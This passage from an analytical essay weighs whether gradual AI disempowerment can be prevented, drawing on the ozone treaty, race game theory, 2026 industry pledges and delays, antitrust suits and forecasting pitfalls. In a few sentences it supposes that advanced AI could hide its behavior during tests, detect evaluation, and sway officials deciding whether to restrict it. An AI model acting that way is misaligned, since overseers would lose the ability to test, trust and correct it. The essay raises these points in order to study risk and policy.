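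Readers of *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything”* added the African slave trade to their counterexamples. One defended Adams by pointing out that British campaigners founded a society against the trade in 1787 and ended it in the British Empire within twenty years. But the trade had already lasted more than two and a half centuries. The traders had always known what they were doing to their captives, and they profited from it. Counting only disasters that threaten the powerful would leave out all such cases.

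A fair sample would have to start from warnings rather than outcomes. Researchers could draw warnings at random from old newspapers, scientific assessments and government risk registers, without knowing what happened next. They would fix a deadline and a definition of prevention in advance, then ask independent experts which dangers had been real and what would have happened if nobody had acted, though the answer to the second question would always be uncertain. They would also need to record the features in the table above, because they could infer little about climate change from a high success rate on problems like the year 2000 fault.

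Even a good sample of past hazards might be too small to estimate precisely how often people prevent such disasters. If they had prevented 15 of 20 comparable disasters, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 51% to 91%, and there have probably been fewer than 20 hazards comparable to advanced AI.

### Why AI may be harder than ozone

People who gave up aerosol sprays could use a pump spray or stick deodorant. AI that can write software, translate documents and help with medical research has no similar replacement. However, nobody had a full set of substitutes for CFCs in 1974 either. Companies developed substitutes once regulation and public pressure gave them a reason to, and the final cost was lower than the EPA had expected. Regulators also started with sprays, the easiest use to replace. With AI, they could start by allowing specialized systems, such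 as one that reads X-rays, while slowing down the most general ones.

This helps only if the harm comes from something people can do without. A chemist could check whether a new refrigerant kept food cold without releasing chlorine. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, AI causes harm by doing people's work well and cheaply, so what makes it useful is much harder to separate from what makes it dangerous. For slow-building risk, this difference probably weakens the comparison between AI and ozone more than any other.

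With ozone, the rewards for being first also encouraged safety. DuPont hoped to lead the market in substitutes, and no country expected to gain global dominance by making the most CFCs. A company or government that leads in AI may expect huge profits or a military advantage, but the size of this prize is uncertain. If rivals can copy a new model within months, the leader has less to gain from hurrying. Customers and regulators could also reward the first company to make a demonstrably safe system, as they rewarded the makers of safe refrigerants. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such changes would lower enmity, but even a little enmity could still lead teams to cut back on safety.

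AI also looks too fast to control in some respects. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and AI capabilities have recently been doubling in months. But governments needed only the last two of those years, after the ozone hole was discovered, and slow adoption of AI may give them time. AI looks easier to control in other respects, because people can withdraw a system faster than they can remove CFCs from the air. A company that switches off a model stops its direct effects that day, whereas some CFCs last for a century. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a profession that has lost its skills may need decades to rebuild them.

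Another difference is that AI may obstruct the response, which CFCs could not do. An advanced AI system might hide its behavior during a test, and officials might depend on similar systems for advice about whether to restrict them. Optimists can reply that earlier hazards had capable human defenders, and that CFC producers lost despite an aggressive campaign against the science. People have also fought hazards that adapt, such as bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics, although one of Adams's critics reasonably said that the outcome of that fight was still undecided.

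The reply works for companies but is weaker for the AI systems themselves, because the campaign against the ozone science could not affect the instruments in Antarctica. If the systems people use to measure AI's influence are also unreliable, AI looks more like the cod fishery, where the government managed a stock that was much smaller than it thought. Governments could reduce this danger, at some expense, by keeping some measurements and advisers independent of AI.

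Finally, people may not get a second try with AI if they pass a point of no return. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak, and its members strengthened it within three years. Enough cod survived for a small fishery to reopen after 32 years. If people permanently lost their influence over an automated economy, they couldn't pass a better law.

A defender of the slow-disaster argument can answer that people get many tries before that point, and that this is the main advantage of a slow-building risk. The year 2000 bug also had a deadline that nobody could postpone, and people met it largely because they could rehearse. An owner who set a computer's clock forward saw roughly what would happen on January 1. Developers and regulators can run trials with AI, but a test on one firm or one city can't reproduce the effects of a whole economy depending on it, and some models can detect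 when they are being tested. Early tries are less useful if these limits keep people from telling whether the tries succeeded.

### What makes prevention easier with AI

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. These companies need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the chip supply is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines TSMC uses to print their extremely fine circuits. The chips sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a town, which would be much easier for inspectors to find than every coal boiler or fishing boat.

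Regulators could use this concentration much as they did with CFCs. The Montreal Protocol limited the production and import of the chemicals, so governments didn't have to supervise hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. Limits on chips or on the training of new models would likewise affect thousands of employers and public agencies without needing their agreement. This would partly solve the problem that some of them will always refuse to hold back.

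AI developers have also been more open about the danger than CFC producers were at first. DuPont spent years disputing the ozone hypothesis, while several heads of AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe before any has occurred. That should make it easier to raise awareness of the risk, although an executive can warn about extinction and still dispute that the company's next model would contribute to it.

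The concentration may not last, because designers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips and China is trying to build its own supply chain. A few companies can also be harder to restrain than many if governments see them as national assets, as Britain saw Imperial Chemical Industries, its main CFC producer.

Limiting production is also a blunter tool for AI than it was for CFCs. A CFC molecule does the same damage whoever releases it, so less production always meant less harm. A limit on AI chips would reduce beneficial uses, such as helping a hospital diagnose cancer, along with harmful ones, such as helping a government replace officials who might refuse its orders. The limit might also come too late. If existing models and chips are enough to replace most workers over twenty years, stopping the production of new ones would not prevent that.

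## How AI developers and states could restrain themselves together

Developers and governments would have to hold back together, whichever part of AI they chose to limit. How hard that is depends on whether they face a prisoner's dilemma, where promises do little unless there is a penalty for breaking them, or an assurance game, where good evidence that rivals will also hold back can be enough.

### Which game developers are playing

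In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace objects to calling AI an arms race and assuming that restraint is hopeless. A country usually gains something by having more weapons than its rival, but a developer gains nothing by being the first to build an AI it cannot control. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have chosen not to pursue, such as human cloning, and notes that genetic engineers in the 1970s organized a moratorium on some of their own experiments. In a 2023 article for *Time*, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but someone may start to run because they expect a clumsier neighbor to run first.

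The Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* takes the same position. Whether this is right depends on how dangerous developers think racing is and how much they value winning. Suppose a developer, A, values winning a race at 100, coming second at 40, and joint restraint at 80. If A and its rival B both race, each is equally likely to win, so racing is worth 70 to A on average, before counting the risk of disaster. But each developer that races has a chance q of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows A's expected payoffs under three beliefs about q.

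| | q = 5% | q = 30% | q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Only A races | 95 | 70 | 40 |
| Both race | 63 | 34 | 11 |
| Only B races | 38 | 28 | 16 |
| Resulting game | prisoner's dilemma | assurance game | A should hold back whatever B does |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when q passes 20%, because racing alone is then worth less than joint restraint. When q is above about 43%, A should hold back even if B races.

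Beliefs about the prize matter just as much. If joint restraint were worth 95, because the developers expected to share a profitable market, the game would become an assurance game once q reached 5%. If winning were worth 200, because it meant lasting dominance, the developers would stay in a prisoner's dilemma until q reached 60%. People who disagree about which game the developers are in may therefore agree on the game theory but disagree about how dangerous AI is or how much the winner gets.

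Grace's argument works best for a decisive risk that developers consider large. When a risk builds slowly, each developer adds only a little to the danger and may profit for decades before a catastrophe, so its situation is closer to the left-hand column.

One confident developer is also enough to start a race. If A thinks q is 5%, it races whatever B does. B may think q is 30% and prefer joint restraint, but if it knows that A will race, it will race too, because racing then yields 34 rather than 28. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes a similar problem, in which each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

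### Five factors and three kinds of solution

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each factor changes one term in the earlier game. R is the payoff from joint restraint, T from racing alone, P from a joint race, and S from holding back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a developer should hold back when

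p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what it gains by matching a cautious rival, and the right side is what it loses by being cautious while the rival races, each multiplied by its probability. The examples in the last column below aren't from the paper.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | the developer expects others to cooperate | raises p | inspectors inside each company |
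| Shared upside | joint restraint is worth more | raises R | a profitable market for safe systems |
| Low exposure | cooperating alone costs less | raises S | a promise that applies only if rivals match it |
| Low advantage | exploiting cautious rivals gains less | lowers T | a fine for racing |
| Shared downside | a joint race is worse for everyone | lowers P | liability for one another's disasters |

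"Exposure" here means what a developer loses by cooperating when others defect, as distinct from personal exposure, which is the decision-maker's own share of a catastrophe.

In the 30% column of the first table, A should hold back if it thinks B has at least a 39% chance of doing so. Inspections that raised A's estimate of that chance from 30% to 50% would change its decision. In the 5% column, A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back, so trust makes no difference. A fine of 20 for racing would turn that game into an assurance game, and a fine of 30 would make holding back A's best choice whatever B did.

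De Neufville and Baum (2021) divide solutions to collective-action problems into government regulation, private markets and community self-organization. They don't expect any one of these to solve every such problem in AI, so they recommend combining them. Governments can impose fines, but they act slowly and their laws don't apply abroad. Markets can reward safety if customers or employees notice it. Companies that organize themselves can start immediately, but they have trouble punishing members that break their promises.

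### What the promises of 2026 require

Developers and governments tried most of these approaches in 2026, mainly the ones that don't involve fines.

| Measure | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised safety policy | February | no pause by Anthropic when rivals are close behind |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter | July | nothing, since it asks governments to act |
| Embedded evaluators | September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to give outside experts employee-like access |
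| Agreement between the United States and China | September | the two governments share information about AI dangers |
| White House accord | September | no legal duty, though six companies accept internal and external auditors |
| Anthropic's waiting period | November | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models |
| OpenAI's statement on superintelligence | November | OpenAI publishes one measure of its progress |
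| Anthropic's proposals for a law | November | nothing unless Congress acts |

None of these measures makes it illegal to develop a more powerful model.

Anthropic previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under a new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is reasonable for one company if replacement is close to 1, because its pause would protect nobody. But if every developer had such a policy, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut safety is greatest.

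A promise to stop if everyone else stops would do more good, at least in an assurance game. Fudan University describes a report that proposes such a pause, in which laboratories in several countries would stop together and each verify that the others had stopped. A company risks little by making a conditional promise, so such promises are easier to obtain but less informative. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, dismisses an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

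### Anthropic's training delay and what restraint costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says his company can also influence rivals through the market, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that the method works best for a leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

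Anthropic's clearest act of restraint is its delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed this stage by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone who steals them can run the model. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the company would extend the delay if necessary.

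Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the company. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says would make up for some of the lost time.

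Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original starting date and will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there could have led to legal trouble, so Anthropic probably postponed something, but the prospectus doesn't show how much difference the delay made.

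Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He had also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman also mention that their September pause put them at a competitive disadvantage. They complain that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

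Neither company has given a figure for lost revenue. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise doesn't prove the delay cost nothing, because the stock was recovering from a fall and index funds had to buy it that day. Anthropic had also released new models on September 22 and November 9, so it was postponing a future product. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It might have released them anyway, but its rivals' caution evidently didn't lead it to stop.

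### What rivals agreed on in public

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter described the AI industry almost exactly as a collective-action problem, referring to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*). The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists headlines reporting that more than 1,100 AI workers had called for the United States to help slow AI and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. A company can endorse such a letter without changing its plans, but the letter at least made it easier for each company to believe that its rivals were worried too.

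Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggested three steps to build more trust. In the first, developers would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. The second step, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, needs agreement and in some cases government help. The third step needs agreement with authoritarian governments.

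The trust that evaluators create depends on what they can publish. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold it, since it could help competitors, but rivals will have to decide whether to trust Anthropic without seeing it.

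On November 30, hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

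OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower score. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores, because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

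Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups of students failed to prevent a loss when nobody knew the threshold at which it began. The students cooperated when they knew the threshold, partly because missing it meant certain loss. AI developers could agree on a threshold, but crossing one that companies chose for convenience won't necessarily cause a disaster, so the agreement needs a penalty. Without one, a developer that crosses the threshold gains an advantage and loses only its reputation for keeping promises.

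The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't provide that penalty. Amodei credits it with recommending steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, which could help companies trust one another. The accord leaves the second step, a common pace, to the companies.

### What a law would change

In June, Amodei called the policy process "slow and rickety" and worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. In a November essay, he asked Congress for a law based on five principles. Developers would assess risks before training, internal use and release, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models and could block dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that helps build its successor and create a broader power to slow development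 that outpaces safety.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable model to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small version of this. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model and can't begin the next until it can use the previous one. Without a wait, it completes six models in two years. A 14-day wait reduces this to five, and a 90-day wait to three.

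The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own rule and decides for itself what counts as safety research. A law would probably need the same exemption, along with evaluators who could question how developers used it.

Unlike a pledge, a law could impose fines large enough to change companies' incentives. It would also reduce replacement, because a company that waited would know its American competitors had to wait too. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees with both points and thinks liability alone would be too weak.

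The law's main limitation for slow-building risk is that it would regulate the most capable models and not how widely people use them. The accounting firm in the earlier example could still replace its staff with a model that had passed every test. Slower progress would give workers and legislators more time to adapt, but they would have to use that time to protect people's influence. Altman and Brockman come closer to this concern because they want to preserve individual agency as well as prevent accidents. However, they don't explain how a limit on intelligence would protect people who have lost their economic leverage.

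### The United States and China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November, according to Freedom Bunker, he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American laboratories slowed down and Chinese developers didn't, the Americans would lose their lead before they had gained the time he wanted.

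AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. If a year's delay in the United States delayed China by six months, the American lead would shrink by six months instead of the twelve that a simple race model predicts. Nobody has measured this effect.

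Amodei also wants to slow China directly. He and OpenAI support three bills that would require closer tracking of exported Nvidia chips, tighten restrictions on the equipment China can buy to make chips, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If these controls worked, they would make it less dangerous for the United States to hold back alone, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

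The two governments' agreement to share information is a modest but useful start. Each would learn sooner if the other had lost control of a system, and might find it easier to believe that the other was afraid. President Trump has shown little interest in going further, and responded to the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that values winning so highly that even a large risk of disaster may not deter them, and their own preference puts them in a prisoner's dilemma.

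### The antitrust obstacle

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need an agreement to go slower, but such an agreement looks much like a cartel. American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and customers who pay for AI expect it to improve.

Four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, on behalf of subscribers across the United States. Their case is based largely on the fact that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on September 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. In November, a judge rejected SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton,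 *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That decision was procedural and doesn't mean the companies made an illegal agreement.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object only to companies replacing competition with a private agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. That position would leave developers in a prisoner's dilemma with two legal options: hold back alone, against their interests, or persuade the government to restrain everyone.

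Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start working on safety. The two may have meant different kinds of cooperation. Mondaq, a legal information service, distinguishes between companies sharing technical information about threats and coordinating when to release models or how quickly to improve them.

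Sharing information about threats is fairly safe under antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of cyberattack information were unlikely to break it. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has suggested that existing law also leaves room for cooperation on AI safety, and has offered to meet any laboratory with concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, notes that existing law already covers dangerous products. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, responded more harshly, saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

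These officials don't say that rivals are allowed to agree to postpone their next models until January. Such an agreement would restrict the products themselves, so it is legally much riskier than telling a competitor about a security flaw. New guidance could clarify what the government would tolerate, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price before a client chose an engineer, and claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Developers would be offering a similar defense if they said that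 competition was making AI unsafe.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey a law don't need to agree with one another. A court could have the same effect by ordering several companies to stop at once. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Developers also face a separate lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

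### Whether developers lobby for restraint

In 2025, Matthew Barnett suggested testing whether developers are trapped in a race by checking whether they lobby for slower progress internationally. A trapped developer should want governments to slow everyone down, while one that is happy with the pace has no reason to lobby for this.

The evidence at the time largely supported Barnett. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that in June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. He asked Congress instead for a transparency standard, which would have required companies to disclose risks but not to slow down. Anthropic was already one of the developers most favorable to regulation.

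By the end of 2026, Amodei was asking Congress to require a wait between models and the United States to seek international coordination. OpenAI wanted common limits on superintelligence, though its November 30 statement doesn't give governments a specific role in setting them. The result of Barnett's test is now different for these two companies, at least if public statements count as lobbying. They haven't asked for everything that people worried about extinction might want, since Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

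A company's private requests are better evidence, and Anthropic's record on those is less clear. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that, according to Politico, Anthropic had been promoting to Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only to prevent an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Gradual harm would rarely qualify as imminent. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the report, an Anthropic employee said the company would change the language about state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas.

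The proposal for a compulsory wait also has no published bill text or sponsor yet. Executives can safely ask for restrictions they don't expect to get, because they would earn a reputation for responsibility and could keep racing when Congress failed to act. Their requests will be more credible if they keep supporting a bill once it seems likely to pass.

Developers that seem sincere when they lobby for common rules may be trapped, or they may only want to burden smaller competitors. If 90% of trapped developers would lobby, and 60% of those seeking to burden competitors would too, someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should put the chance that a lobbying developer is trapped at 60%.

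### Trapped companies, protected incumbents or a cartel

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, prefers the less flattering explanation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks compared what Amodei wants to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which many Americans associate with long queues and paperwork. Sacks has also said that if Amodei really believes advanced AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei can answer that a less careful rival would take Anthropic's place, but that answer is convenient for him, and the chief executive of any competing company could give it too.

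The economic part of the objection is stronger. Regulation often has fixed costs that large companies can afford more easily. A compliance department costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but 10% if it earned $500 million. Some AI bills exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute that this spares them the burden. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, adds that Amodei hardly considers how to control the officials who would regulate AI.

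But a desire to protect incumbents explains expensive audits and the override of state laws in Anthropic's draft better than it explains a 90-day wait. The wait would take away much of the leading company's lead and do little to a startup that had no frontier model. A company that had fallen behind might welcome the wait, and one critic suspects this of Anthropic. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Anthropic leads the industry and wants to keep others out, though different people make the two complaints.

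A rule can work even when its supporters have mixed motives. DuPont hoped to profit from substitutes when it supported limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Legislators can test a developer's sincerity by keeping the parts of its proposal that burden it and removing the parts that protect it. For example, they could adopt the waiting period and independent testing, but keep state laws in force and pay for small companies' tests.

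The public evidence for an unlawful agreement is weaker. Executives can endorse the same essay on the same day without promising each other anything. OpenAI and Anthropic also released competing models within minutes of each other on September 22, which would be odd if they had just agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs could still win if private messages contained an agreement, because companies can break the law by making a cartel agreement even if they don't keep it.

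A real collective-action problem explains more of the companies' behavior than the other two explanations do. The companies ask for common rules, make small sacrifices on their own, complain about those sacrifices and keep releasing new models. But not every developer wants common rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said laboratories should police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. If he thinks the danger is small, better evidence might change his mind, but until then his rivals have to plan on the assumption that Meta won't wait.

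## Estimating whether a slow-building risk will be prevented

One developer that refuses to wait can undo an agreement among all the others, and even a complete agreement fails if it comes too late or relies on a remedy that doesn't work. A simple way to estimate the chance of prevention is to multiply the chances of success at each step, as in the earlier example of warning shots. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

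| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the harm in time | 80% | 80% |
| Those who could stop it are willing to | 70% | 56% |
| They manage to coordinate | 50% | 28% |
| The remedy works | 60% | 17% |

The overall chance of prevention is only about 17%, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail. The same improvement helps most at the weakest step. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of coordination would raise the overall chance to about 20%, while adding ten to the chance of noticing the risk would raise it to about 19%.

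A slow-building risk may allow several attempts at prevention. If people get three independent attempts, each with a 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43%. Slowness helps mainly by allowing more attempts, since it could raise or lower the chance that any single attempt succeeds.

As with warning shots, the gain shrinks when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose the estimate for coordination is 50% because nobody knows which game the developers are in. They will coordinate every time if it is an assurance game, but never if it is a prisoner's dilemma without penalties, however often they try. The next table, also an illustration, shows how much difference this makes.

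| What stays the same in every attempt | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 42% | 84% |
| Whether they can coordinate | 17% | 35% | 49% |
| Whether they can coordinate and whether the remedy works | 17% | 27% | 30% |
| Everything | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Real attempts at prevention also change the odds that later attempts will succeed. The members of the Montreal Protocol did better on their second attempt, but if people are losing their leverage over institutions, each attempt may be harder than the last.

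### Where such estimates go wrong

In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, for a combined chance of under 2%. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* says a low forecast may have been reasonable at the start. Silver's likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate strong enough to pass four stages would still have only a 50% chance of passing each of the other two.

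Multiplying the chances of each step needed to prevent a risk is correct if each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. But many people hesitate to put any step above 80%, and ten steps at 80% come to about 11%, whatever the subject. A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways the risk could be prevented. For example, customers might abandon a dangerous product even if a treaty fails.

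These errors make forecasters underestimate the probability of whatever outcome a chain ends in, whether prevention or catastrophe. Forecasters can check for this by building a chain for each outcome. If the danger is real, the two probabilities should add up to 100%, so estimates of 17% for prevention and 6% for catastrophe leave 77% unaccounted for.

Treating related events as independent can be a serious mistake. At the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her two babies, a pediatrician put the chance of one cot death in such a family at about 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. As Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains, cot deaths tend to run in families, so a second is more likely after a first. Clark spent more than three years in prison before an appeal court overturned her conviction.

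The steps towards prevention are probably related too, because a danger that is easy to see also makes people more willing to act. Suppose that in half of all possible futures the danger is obvious and easy to fix, so each of the four steps has a 90% chance of success, and that in the other half each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 6%, but the actual chance that all four succeed is 33%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance that a single attempt will succeed and overestimates the chance that a series of attempts will.

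Forecasters can also ignore how people will respond to a risk (sleepwalk bias) or count that response twice. Suppose an expert estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe, having already allowed for regulation. A reader who multiplies this by a 58% chance that prevention fails gets 5.8%, which counts the regulation twice.

Remedies overlap in a similar way. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater for new germs would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever is adopted second removes only a quarter of a point. Adding up the separate benefits would lead to the wrong conclusion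 that the two measures together eliminate the risk.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can become wrong because people believe it. As another invented example, suppose a panel of experts announces a risk p, and governments work harder the higher p is, so the true risk becomes

0.6 − 0.5p

If the panel announces a 60% risk, governments' efforts bring the risk down to 30%, and the panel seems to have exaggerated. If it then announces 30%, governments relax and the risk rises to 45%. The announced risk, p, matches the resulting risk only if p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4.

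The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* calls it a paradox that some forecasts change the outcomes they predict. A reader replied that if the outcome changes smoothly with the announced forecast, there is always at least one forecast that remains correct after it is announced. A sudden jump can rule this out. For example, if governments act only when the announced risk is at least 50%, and their action cuts the risk from 60% to 10%, every forecast is wrong. In practice, forecasters seldom know exactly what would trigger a response, so from their point of view the risk changes gradually with the forecast, and the reader is probably right about most real cases.

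But an exaggerated forecast can do more good than the consistent one. In the smooth example, announcing a 100% risk would cut the true risk to 10%. Experts who want to prevent a disaster therefore have a reason to exaggerate, at least until governments stop believing them. A milder example in the essay is climate scientists, who usually make more conservative claims in their papers than in the popular media.

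The essay recommends conditional forecasts, which give the risk for a stated response. The panel could say that the risk is 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they make the greatest possible effort. Publishing these forecasts may change what governments do, but not the risk that goes with each choice. Governments can also see from the two figures how much their choice matters, which they couldn't see from a single forecast of 40%.

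Conditional forecasts can also reveal what people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters accept both of the panel's figures and assume governments will either make the full effort or do nothing. One thinks the full effort is 90% likely, so she puts the overall risk at 15%. The other thinks it is only 20% likely, so he puts the risk at 50%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about what governments will do, though the gap looks like a disagreement about AI.

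A conditional forecast needs a specific condition. "If governments respond adequately" is nearly circular, because people will call a response adequate if it works. A better condition would be that American law requires a 60-day wait between frontier models by 2030. Even then, the forecast may not measure the law's effect. Congress is more likely to pass such a law after frightening incidents, so the risk could be higher in futures with the law than in futures without it, even though the law itself reduces the risk.

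### How much society's response divided forecasters

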